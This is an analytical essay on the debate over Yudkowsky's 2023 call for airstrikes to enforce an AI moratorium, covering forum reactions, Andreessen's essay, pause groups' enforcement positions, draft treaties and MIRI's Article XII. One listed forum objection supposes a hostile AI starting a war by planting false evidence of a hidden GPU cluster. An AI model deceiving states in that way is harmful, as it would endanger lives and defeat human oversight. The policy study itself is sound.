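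Another reader compared the article to a huge rock thrown at the Overton window, for good or ill, and expected it to make life harder for other safety researchers. Someone else did not see why it would, and worried more that if the pause letter failed, its supporters might look bad when they came back with a better one.

Much of the argument concerned the word "violence". One LessWrong reader predicted that the enforcement passage would inflame people, but argued that it was no more a call for violence than a chemical weapons treaty is. Others replied that a country that has not joined a treaty is not breaking it, so attacking that country would be preventive war. They compared this to supporting the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which they thought could fairly be described as a call for violence. A defender of Yudkowsky feared that if people kept repeating that he had advocated violence, outsiders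 would imagine one country bombing data centers on its own, because simple messages spread faster than complicated ones. Futurism's headline is a fair example of what this defender feared.

The fullest objection to strikes on non-signatories was a post on the EA Forum. Its author asked readers to imagine China ordering the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes. The author put the chance that Washington would comply below 1 percent, because giving in would invite further ultimatums, and expected the Americans to speed up their AI research and hide their data centers instead. A coalition that threatened a nuclear-armed outsider would, on this argument, get the same response. The author made three further points:

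- A world alarmed enough to risk nuclear war over AI could use sanctions, or cut off a country's supply of chips, before it considered bombing.
- It would be wrong to bomb a small country, such as Uganda, for building an AI to find a cure for a disease.
- A hostile AI could start a war by planting false evidence of a hidden GPU cluster.

Much of the disagreement depended on how likely people thought catastrophe was. The post conceded that the proposal might make sense for someone who thought extinction nearly certain, but rejected it because most people on the forum thought extinction much less likely. A commenter who put the risk below 20 percent praised Yudkowsky's honesty and called the plan insane. Others replied that even a 10 or 20 percent chance of everyone dying would justify much the same policy. The policy therefore divided people by how certain they were of doom, and a campaign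 for a halt also needs support from those who are less certain.

Readers could reject the strikes and still support the cause. One of the angriest commenters thought that bombing Chinese data centers would be suicidal, but was also frightened of advanced AI. After reading the sentence about airstrikes, this commenter still favoured international treaties, at least for the moment.

Forum readers also tried to guess how outsiders would react. One reader sent the article to four friends who had no connection with AI work. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured slowing development drastically. Another supported safeguards and thought the article overwrought. Four friends of a forum member are not a representative sample of the public. A different commenter argued that the danger of guilt by association was shrinking because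 people as different as Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, were now talking about the risks. The commenter thought this would make it harder for audiences to treat everyone who was worried as a follower of Yudkowsky.

### Marc Andreessen's essay

That June, the investor Marc Andreessen lumped them together anyway. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrowed a distinction from the history of alcohol prohibition to describe the people who want AI regulated. "Baptists" sincerely believe in the danger, while "Bootleggers" expect to profit from the rules.

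His main reply to the fear that AI will kill everyone was that software is not alive and so cannot want anything. He called the restrictions the Baptists wanted bizarre and extreme, and said they included a total ban on AI development and went "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He linked to the TIME article and to a blog post about "lunatics" willing to risk a global nuclear war.

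Andreessen's list goes further than Vice did, because it includes nuclear war among the restrictions that people are arguing for. Yudkowsky wrote about running some risk of a nuclear exchange, and even the hostile blog post is about risk.

Andreessen also changed who appeared to be making the demands. The passage attributes them to "these actors" without naming Yudkowsky, and the sentence before it notes that some of the believers helped to invent the technology. His links there include news coverage of Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton had not called for airstrikes, but a reader could easily conclude that eminent researchers were doing so. Alan Jacobs, a writer who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen had presented Yudkowsky's extreme position as that of AI's critics in general. Jacobs himself thought Yudkowsky "pretty weird" and about as extreme as critics of AI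 get. Associating other critics with Yudkowsky's demands in this way would raise p in the earlier formula.

Andreessen also cited the talk of airstrikes as a reason to question his opponents' motives. He complained that they offered no testable hypothesis, and said he would question why they held their position, which he normally avoided doing, because it was so extreme and was "already calling for physical violence". He suggested that some AI developers exaggerate the danger to advertise the importance of their work, that other people are paid to be alarmed, and that a cult had formed around the subject. He wrote that California was famous for cults, among them the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and that cults find it hard to stay on the right side of the line that "ultimately leads to violence and death". Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*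 quotes him as writing that the cult had drawn in industry experts, "fringe characters" and wealthy donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Andreessen could have made much of this case without Yudkowsky, because Bankman-Fried's money and the closeness of the Bay Area scene would have been enough for a charge of cultishness. But he would have struggled to compare supporters of a six-month pause to the Manson Family without the violence in Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence.

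It is less clear that the essay cost the campaign any support. Andreessen thought the idea of AI deciding to kill people was a category error, and he had money in the industry, so he would surely have opposed a halt anyway. His reason for writing even suggests that the campaign was doing well. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he told the Stratechery podcast that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". He may have exaggerated, since alarm in Washington made his essay more necessary. Still, ten weeks after the TIME article, one of the industry's best-known investors was worried that officials were taking the danger too seriously, which would be surprising if the talk of airstrikes had already turned them away.

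Andreessen returned to the theme that summer. A forum post, *Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial*, summarises an interview in which he argued that the "doomsayers" met every criterion for an apocalyptic cult, including advocating physical violence. By October he had made an accusation that did not depend on Yudkowsky. In a manifesto that 404 Media quoted, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have averted if it had not been blocked were "a form of murder". 404 Media's writer replied that he was fighting a strawman.

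Other critics also treated one man's proposal as the view of a movement. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, wrote that AI doomers were everywhere and "want to start blowing up stuff", and gave Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal as his example. He also blamed podcast hosts for letting Yudkowsky discuss it unchallenged. Like Solana, he was irritated that people who heard the proposal had not recoiled from it.

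Clear cases of lobbying groups or elected officials using the sentence in 2024 and 2025 are hard to find. They may have raised it in private meetings, which leave few records, or they may have found the word "doomer" just as effective as quoting it. The public attacks of 2023 came from people who already disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger, and none of them claimed to have favoured a pause until they read about the airstrikes. People who read Andreessen before they had an opinion are the more important audience, but no known survey measured what they thought the campaigners wanted.

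## How pause campaigners and policy organisations handled enforcement

Organisations that want to slow or stop AI have handled enforcement in four ways. Some leave it out, some mention it in general terms, some list steps short of war, and a few say that states may have to use force. Leaving it out makes a statement easier to sign, but readers who have heard talk of airstrikes then have to guess whether the signers want them too. People can more easily assume that a campaigner supports airstrikes if she has never said how she would deal with a country that refuses to stop.

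### What the organisations wrote

In a one-sentence statement in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy to enforce, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it. But the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, later co-wrote the 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, up to strikes on data centers. The lack of any mention of enforcement in the statement is therefore little evidence of what the Center's leadership would accept.

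The Future of Life Institute gave details about enforcement when it was writing for legislators, but not when it was collecting signatures. In the pause letter, it asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if necessary, without specifying how. Its policy recommendations, published a few weeks later, included outside audits, control over access to large amounts of computing power, national AI agencies and legal liability for harm. In October 2025 the Institute published a very short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not mention enforcement.

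ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, asked British parliamentarians to support a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement did not discuss other countries. *A Narrow Path*, the group's 2024 policy plan, proposed a twenty-year ban on superintelligence, licences for developers of powerful systems, and international institutions to oversee these measures.

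In 2024, the Center for AI Policy in Washington drafted a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to get a licence from a new federal regulator. It would also have given the government emergency powers to stop a dangerous project quickly. A bill like this can be tough without raising the subject of airstrikes, because its coercive powers would apply to companies under American jurisdiction, not to foreign governments.

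PauseAI, an international protest group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that would bind foreign governments to a pause. Its proposal lists non-military steps, including an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, tracking of chip sales, and protection for whistleblowers. The executive director of its American branch has argued that each developer has a moral duty to stop whether or not the others do. She also personally thinks that a pause by one country would be safer than no pause. On that view, the United States could stop first and deal with China's refusal later, although this would not be a worldwide halt. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence" after an attack in 2026. That statement responded to a private crime and does not address how states should treat a country that breaks or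 rejects a treaty.

StopAI, an American group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). It names governments as the enforcers but doesn't say how they should enforce the ban. StopAI uses the most disruptive tactics of the six groups, yet its wording on enforcement is among the vaguest. Yudkowsky, by contrast, combines less disruptive tactics with more specific wording on enforcement.

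None of these campaign texts resembles the airstrike sentence, so a critic who wanted to attribute airstrikes to PauseAI or ControlAI would have to argue that their proposals imply them. The gaps in the more detailed proposals leave room for that argument. MIRI, by contrast, did state in its 2025 book and draft treaty that force may be needed.

### A treaty without penalties

Those gaps are clearest in a complete draft treaty published eight months after the TIME article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to develop an AI system. Andrea Miotti was then at Conjecture, an AI company in London, and went on to lead ControlAI.

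The draft would require states to regulate systems that took more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) to develop and to prohibit those that took more than 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the upper limit. The ban also covers possession and use, whether civilian or military, so a country that joined would have had to give up GPT-4. States would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as training methods improved.

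A new international agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level and superhuman systems. This makes the proposal a pause rather than a halt, though possibly a very long one. A separate clause bans AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much computing power they need.

The inspection provisions are mostly duties to report and promises to negotiate. Each state would declare the size and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware, and accept that inspectors must be able to verify what happens at declared sites and detect secret ones. But the draft does not give inspectors a right of entry. States recognise "the need for" a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate within their borders, and undertake to negotiate one in good faith. They make the same promise about the agency that would check compliance.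 A government could therefore ratify the treaty, declare its data centers and spend years negotiating over who may visit them.

The draft is firmer about emergencies. It would require every state to have a tested plan for detecting dangerous development and stopping it quickly, for instance by ending a training run as it crosses the threshold or by cutting off outside access to a dangerous model. The clause does not expressly limit these plans to a state's own territory, and a determined reader could stretch it to cover action abroad, but both examples are steps a government would take against companies at home.

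If a member state breaks the cap, the general enforcement clause obliges the others "to take appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement of this treaty", but it does not define which measures are appropriate. The treaty has no list of sanctions and no procedure for finding a state in breach. Members must report suspected violations and settle disagreements about what the treaty requires "by negotiation or by other peaceful means". A state can leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as a government convinced that it was about to lose the AI race surely would.

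The draft comes closest to mentioning force in a clause that requires states to report to the United Nations Security Council any individual or group they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI. Under the UN Charter, the Council can impose sanctions and authorise military action. It is the only body that could lawfully order an airstrike, but the draft doesn't call for one. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, could each veto such an order. So could Russia, which Yudkowsky used as his example of a state that refuses to join.

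The draft treaty is open to every state but has no clause on those that stay out, so they would face no consequences under it. This matters more than it would in most treaties because the draft would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. Two countries could therefore put it into effect while all the others carried on training AI models. The preamble expresses support for efforts to safeguard the trade in AI chips, but no article forbids members to sell chips to non-members.

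Miotti took some of his principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but he did not adopt its rule barring members from trading certain dangerous chemicals with countries that have not joined. A similar rule for chips would have given outsiders a reason to join and members a non-military way to respond to those that refused.

The draft therefore omits force and nearly every milder penalty. Miotti's omission is what one would expect from someone following precedent, whatever he thought of airstrikes, so it is not good evidence of embarrassment over the TIME article. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, another of his models, has no penalties either, and governments have dealt with violators outside the treaty, through the Security Council, sanctions and pressure. Diplomats also find it easier to sign a text that leaves penalties for later.

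The preamble to Miotti's draft treaty ranks the danger from AI at least as high as nuclear war, but the operative articles offer negotiation to a state that is bringing it about. Readers who accept the preamble will want to know what happens if negotiation fails, and Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes is one answer. A critic could say that the treaty needs airstrikes and that Miotti leaves them out to be polite. Miotti could reply that chip controls and sanctions come first and might well be enough, but the draft includes neither, which weakens his case.

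### Steps short of force

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan for what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training requires. The older chips would gradually go out of use. People could keep using the AI they have, but no one could practically train its successor for perhaps ten years.

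The plan depends on a very narrow supply chain. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group say that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine fills twenty trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML buys its mirrors from one German company. The group concedes that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on one computer. But going well beyond the frontier systems of 2026 would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and anyone evading the pause would have to convince the world throughout that they were doing something else.

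Chip controls deal well with a country that joins an agreement and cheats. A country that openly refuses to join is not bound by the plan to phase out old chips, so if it already owns several hundred thousand training chips, it can keep using them until they wear out. Control of the supply chain would limit how far and how long it could go, since it could not easily buy replacements. That may be enough if a dangerous system would need hardware that is several generations away, but not if existing chips can already train something catastrophic, which is the situation in which Yudkowsky thought states should be ready to bomb. The choice between chip controls and force thus depends partly on how much more hardware a dangerous system would need.

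The plan also requires countries that support it to control the supply chain. The Mint article counts refined rare earths among the bottlenecks, and China dominates that industry. If China stayed out, it would lose access to some machines and materials but could withhold others. The plan works best as an agreement between the United States and China, but that assumes China, the hardest country to constrain as a non-signatory, has already signed.

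Another way around the problem is to slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies were six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow them closely. Chinese developers learn from American models, methods and published ideas, so they slow down when the Americans do. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies might lose about six months of new models to study, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

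If those figures are right, the United States could regulate its own companies for a while without having to enforce anything against China. But the argument is about a slowdown in which the United States stays ahead. Under an indefinite halt, even a fourteen-month lead would run out, and the question of what to do about China would return.

### The talk among policy staff

Published documents cannot show whether their authors considered force and decided not to mention it. In a LessWrong discussion in March 2025, one participant described the part of the AI policy world that worries about extinction as preoccupied with avoiding gaffes. He said its members try to work out which opinions are publicly acceptable, push those limits very cautiously, and otherwise stay in favour with whoever decides who is respectable. In his account, many of them would admit, if pressed, that military action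 could be appropriate in some situations involving AI, but they don't bring it up because colleagues would think them politically irresponsible.

He also reported conversations in which people tried to convince him that Yudkowsky's mention of military escalation was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. As evidence, they cited Twitter threads and conversations in which opponents made fun of it. He thought their argument had some merit, but that they misunderstood how such communication works. The mockery is poor evidence of harm, since it came from opponents. His account does suggest that some people who work on AI policy believed the mention had done great harm, and that this belief, true or not, discouraged them and others from talking about force.

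A second participant, who worked in Washington policy circles, could not see why talk of military enforcement counted as a gaffe. In Washington, he said, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out ever using the military against it. People there may suspect that a campaigner who refuses to discuss force does not believe her own warning. Yudkowsky hoped candour would have the same benefit with the public, but that benefit depends on listeners already accepting that AI is such a serious threat.

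A third participant thought Yudkowsky could have written a better article for those readers. He considered the substance close to the escalation ladders that strategists draw up, in which a state moves through graded threats and lesser attacks before any strike. But Yudkowsky did not mention a ladder, and he explained too little about how governments would reach an agreement, track the chips, or detect cheating. The participant thought those details would have reassured a neutral official that Yudkowsky understood how much he was asking. He added that few officials have the time or desire to assess an argument from first principles, so they want evidence or the word of experts. On this account, leaving out the steps that would precede airstrikes did more harm than mentioning airstrikes.

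He also disagreed with Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, and said the strategic picture looks very different to someone who puts the chance at 20 or even 50 percent. Yet he thought it was fine that Yudkowsky had written the article, although in 2023 he and others had worried that it would make AI safety as a whole look bad. By 2025 he thought this mattered much less, because people concerned about AI had become numerous and varied, and many had strong reputations with their own audiences. PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks could each make their own case and say they were not like the others. He regretted that people had treated the community's reputation as shared, which gave everyone a veto over what the rest could say.

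He believed that *p* in the earlier formula, the share of the audience that attributes the extreme demand to the moderates, had fallen. That is plausible, since a listener who has met five kinds of critic is less likely to assume that one of them represents the rest. But he was reporting an impression, and he had in mind people who meet these groups through their work. The variety makes no difference to a voter who has heard of only one critic of AI.

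Comments from three participants in an online discussion, all already interested in AI risk, don't show how common any of these attitudes was. This sort of caution also predates the TIME article. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI with his brother Edouard, says that in 2020 several people at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, told them not to talk to the US government about AI. Those people feared that officials would hear that AGI was powerful, ignore the warnings about danger, and start a Manhattan Project to build it. The brothers followed the advice for two weeks, then talked to officials anyway. If his account is accurate, some of the reticence after 2023 was a habit that had formed earlier for a different reason.

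In a late 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris and his brother said they do not expect a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect an AI disaster with a large death toll to push the American and Chinese presidents into a direct deal, and they want the United States to have tools ready to enforce it. When Shapira asked whether to get some bombs ready in case data centers go rogue, Jeremie Harris said that they disagreed with Yudkowsky on this point: "Certain things don’t have to be said."

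That is an objection to discussing military enforcement in public, and it leaves open what a government should be prepared to do. Yudkowsky's two reasons for frankness are deterrence and honesty towards the public. Someone who accepts Harris's rule can still deter another government, because an official can tell it in private what will happen. But they give up honesty towards the public, since voters could support an agreement without knowing that it might lead to war.

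### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026, people who already feared AI argued about whether anyone should stop developing it alone. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a post called "Against SURA". SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that worried employees should quit the leading AI companies, and that companies and countries should stop AI development, even if they expect others to carry on. His definition included "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

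He contrasted Plan A, a worldwide pause, with Plan C, a fallback in which the companies most concerned with safety stay ahead of the rest and use their lead to make their AI safe. He thinks SURA damages Plan C by removing the careful people from the race. He still prefers a pause, and wrote in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree to stop together, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves.

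Enforcement against other countries is part of Plan A, which both sides would welcome, so they had little reason to argue about it. SURA, as Alexander defines it, asks people to stop without forcing anybody else to. Plan C deals with rivals by staying ahead of them. Alexander had made a similar complaint in an earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. In it, the supporter of a pause wants to discuss whether China would refuse an agreement or secretly break it, but the opponent keeps arguing that America would be foolish to stop alone. While a debate is stuck on that point, nobody discusses what to do about a violation.

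The replies to Alexander proposed other ways of dealing with those who do not pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a conditional pause in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes training if its competitors do not follow. The threat of resuming might work between companies, but resuming would end a halt rather than enforce it. Irving also noted that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies tend not to do. Governments deciding whether to bomb a suspected GPU cluster would have the same difficulty, with much more at stake.

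Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on moral grounds to Plan C, under which a small group decides that it is good and races ahead for everyone's benefit. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) cited Alexander's older essays, which argued that violence serves good and bad causes equally well, while honest debate favours those who are right. The essays also held that people should behave in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. This principle would be at least as strong an objection to a coalition that bombs outsiders, because its members would have to accept being bombed by a rival coalition that was just as sure of itself.

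Military enforcement came up directly in one exchange between Scott Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* reproduces an abridged version. Habryka thought it obvious that one should "be willing to risk war" to stop a foreign laboratory from developing superintelligence. Alexander answered that this applies only in the small fraction of possible futures where the American government takes the danger very seriously and China does not. He thought a really good version of Plan C had a better than 90 percent chance of working, and Habryka found that confidence extremely wild.

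Habryka's sentence is in some ways broader than Yudkowsky's. As quoted, it does not require an international agreement, although the trigger is work on superintelligence rather than building a GPU cluster. Alexander treated it as a policy for unlikely circumstances and did not call it shocking or ask Habryka to withdraw it. The two went on to argue about probabilities. Someone who gives careful racing a 90 percent chance of success has little reason to risk a war, while someone who thinks it will almost certainly fail has a strong reason to.

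In late 2026, two well-known writers could evidently discuss the risk of war over AI without scandal, at least among longtime readers of Yudkowsky. But these readers had argued about the same proposal within hours of its publication in 2023, so this is weak evidence that the Overton window had moved even among them.

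## How later advocates of a halt wrote about force

Habryka was writing for people who had argued with him for years, while MIRI had to address legislators and the general public. From 2024 on, MIRI became as blunt as it could about the danger and the need for a halt, but it discussed force mainly in one article of a long draft treaty, which set conditions on its use. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, kept defending the sentence he had written in 2023.

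### The 2024 communications strategy

In its communications strategy, published on 29 May, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls and international arrangements they would need to stop dangerous development quickly.

MIRI's communications manager reported that several people had advised the institute to be more diplomatic and stay well within the Overton window. MIRI replied that it wanted to "shatter" the window. It argued that plenty of other organisations were already being pragmatic, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Its most important reason, which Yudkowsky had given in 2023, was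 that policymakers would accept such a large demand only if they understood the danger.

The strategy says that MIRI wants frontier AI shut down everywhere, but it does not mention military force or say what should happen to a country that refuses. MIRI accepted that its bluntness might lose it some invitations, but it was referring to bluntness about extinction and the shutdown.

MIRI also planned to put less emphasis on Yudkowsky and to look for another spokesperson. It attributed this to an existing shortage of his time and energy, not to his sentence about airstrikes.

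MIRI's one claim about the Overton window that bears on the sentence was that having its preferred measures "in play" would help a lot, even if they were not universally popular. It offered no evidence for this and said the effect of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure.

### The book and the draft treaty

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They repeat Yudkowsky's 2023 warning about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and accept that states may have to use force to enforce a ban. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, gives the details. MIRI explains that many people, including members of both houses of Congress, had asked what legislation would help. If so, some legislators still sought MIRI's advice two years after Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes.

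In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, published another version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two versions differ most in who would be in charge. The website's version has an executive council of fifteen, which reserves seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decides most questions by majority. In the November version, the United States and China lead the coalition and start as the only members of its council, which acts by consensus. The article on force has almost the same wording in both.

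Both versions prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in Miotti's draft. They also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used NVIDIA AI chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, sixteen would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so secret training on a smaller cluster would be very slow.

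Under Article XII, a member state may take what both drafts call "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". In their notes, Scher and colleagues give narrowly targeted airstrikes as an example of a last resort.

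The action must be necessary and proportionate. The state taking it must limit civilian harm where practical and publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a regime. The executive council then reviews what the state did.

The draft answers much of the complaint, made in the policy discussion in 2025, that Yudkowsky had left out the steps before an airstrike and the means of tracking chips and detecting cheating. A neutral official could see that somebody had thought about them. But several of the safeguards are weaker than they look.

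A single member can act on its own judgment, because the council reviews a strike only afterward. In the November version, the United States and China could each presumably block a finding against itself. The acting state also decides whether an emergency excuses it from trying sanctions first. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes (36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it), hoping that members will wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

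The trigger also covers more than attempts to build superintelligence, though it is stricter than Yudkowsky's 2023 trigger. In the website's version, members would presume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A country that trained a similar model under the treaty could therefore face Protective Actions, though a strike would still have to be proportionate.

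### Countries that do not join

Unlike the airstrike sentence, the draft treaty permits force against members as well as non-signatories. Members would not have to enforce the ban on non-signatories themselves, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to do so. Under the website's version, only members could own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, so non-signatories would be expected to give up any they had.

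Forum readers had objected in 2023 that a country outside a treaty cannot break it. MIRI answers in Article XII of its draft that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, so a state may act first in self-defence. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter in support, but this stretches the article, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Even lawyers who allow a state to strike before an attack comes usually have an armed attack in mind rather than a rival's research project.

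Members also agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. This largely solves the problem of consent for countries that sign. A country that hasn't signed has made no such promise, so it could call the same strike an act of war and respond accordingly. This is still the most dangerous case, and it is the one Yudkowsky had in mind in 2023.

MIRI mainly aims to make the use of force against countries outside the agreement rare. Its LessWrong post on non-signatories proposes that countries that join get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and that poorer members also get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs paid. Countries that stay out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Their existing chips would gradually wear out. Researchers who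 moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. If a country still made credible progress towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware and, in extreme cases, destroying it.

Miotti's draft had almost none of these intermediate steps. But the steps, like the plan for a hardwired pause, would be much weaker if China refused to join.

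MIRI's own precedents also show why it keeps force as the last step. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and has kept them despite crippling sanctions from most of the world. In a note to the website's draft, MIRI adds that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the treaty. The treaty can count as a success despite these four failures, but if MIRI is right about the danger, a single failure would be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

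### Where readers would come across the force

Someone who read only the main text of the November report could easily miss the military part. Scher and colleagues write there that members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "escalate to other means at their disposal", and their overview diagram includes the phrase "Disrupt ASI development if needed". They name military action in Article XII, which is in an appendix. The whole treaty is in that appendix, so this may just be how they organised the report, but a legislator could still read the argument for the treaty without finding anything as quotable as the airstrike sentence.

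However, MIRI addressed the subject openly in *The Coalition* (2025), published the same month. *The Coalition* presents a "defensive military coalition" as a key way to understand the agreement. It compares the agreement to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat, and argues that the usual comparison with nuclear non-proliferation has shortcomings.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave force implicit, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because they think states are easier to deter when they know what response to expect, which was also one of Yudkowsky's reasons in 2023. They add that an explicit article can include limits to prevent abuse. That is a good reason to discuss force in a treaty, but it does little to justify Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes, which came with no limits.

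By May 2026, MIRI was presenting its treaty as a way to avoid war, whereas Yudkowsky had asked governments in TIME to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the idea that states that understand the danger may attack each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. The agreement is supposed to make this less likely through inspections, a way to settle disputes, and sanctions to try first. Military action remains available "in extremis". This case is probably easier for a nervous politician to defend, although states would have the same powers under Article XII however MIRI describes them.

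### Yudkowsky's defence of the sentence

Yudkowsky defended his 2023 wording after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2026. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he said that TIME had given him one day to write the article, but that he had worded that part quite carefully. He had never written the words "bombing datacenters", and he called people who attributed them to him liars. He thought his actual sentence, even out of context, was obviously about states protecting a ban.

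He has a point about invented quotations. But in the fragment he quotes, only the word "rogue" hints at a ban. The 2023 passage mentions the agreement and the moratorium earlier, so someone who saw only the fragment could take "rogue" to mean many things. He also describes the force as protecting a "previously successful ban from disruption", which suggests that the target had agreed to the ban and then broken it, but the 2023 passage was about a country that had never agreed to it.

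He also said he mentioned enforcement because the same critics would otherwise have called him too naive to realise that somebody might have to enforce his "pretty treaty". Any estimate of the harm the sentence did has to allow for the fact that an article without the airstrikes would have attracted some ridicule too. But a charge of naivety is harder to hold against a whole movement than a charge of wanting war.

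His new example was North Korea, which he said may have around fifty nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would want diplomats to say that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that conventional weapons would destroy the data center unless North Korea shut it down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but would take the risk. This version has a warning, a chance to comply, and two named enforcers who are usually rivals. It is also easier for American readers to accept, because few of them would mind much about a North Korean data center, whereas in 2023 many readers had imagined a strike on China.

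| | TIME article, 2023 | Article XII, 2025 | Yudkowsky's essay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use force | Governments, with "allied nuclear countries" running the risk | Any member state | The United States and China, in his example |
| What triggers it | Building a GPU cluster | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence, or of an imminent attempt | Building an unmonitored data center |
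| Steps before force | None mentioned | Sanctions, visa bans, appeal to the Security Council and others, except in emergencies | Diplomacy and an explicit warning |
| Possible targets | Non-signatories | Non-signatories and members | A non-signatory, in his example |
| Risk of nuclear war | Accepted openly | Not mentioned | Accepted openly |

Yudkowsky also reports in the essay that the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers asked him what he thought of it. He told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center in another country, and they later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He does not name them, but the description fits a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. He was pleased and rather surprised to have had any influence. If his account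 is right, some politicians were willing to consult him three years after the TIME article, and his advice led them to a way of dealing with other countries that did not involve force.

### Soares's case for candour

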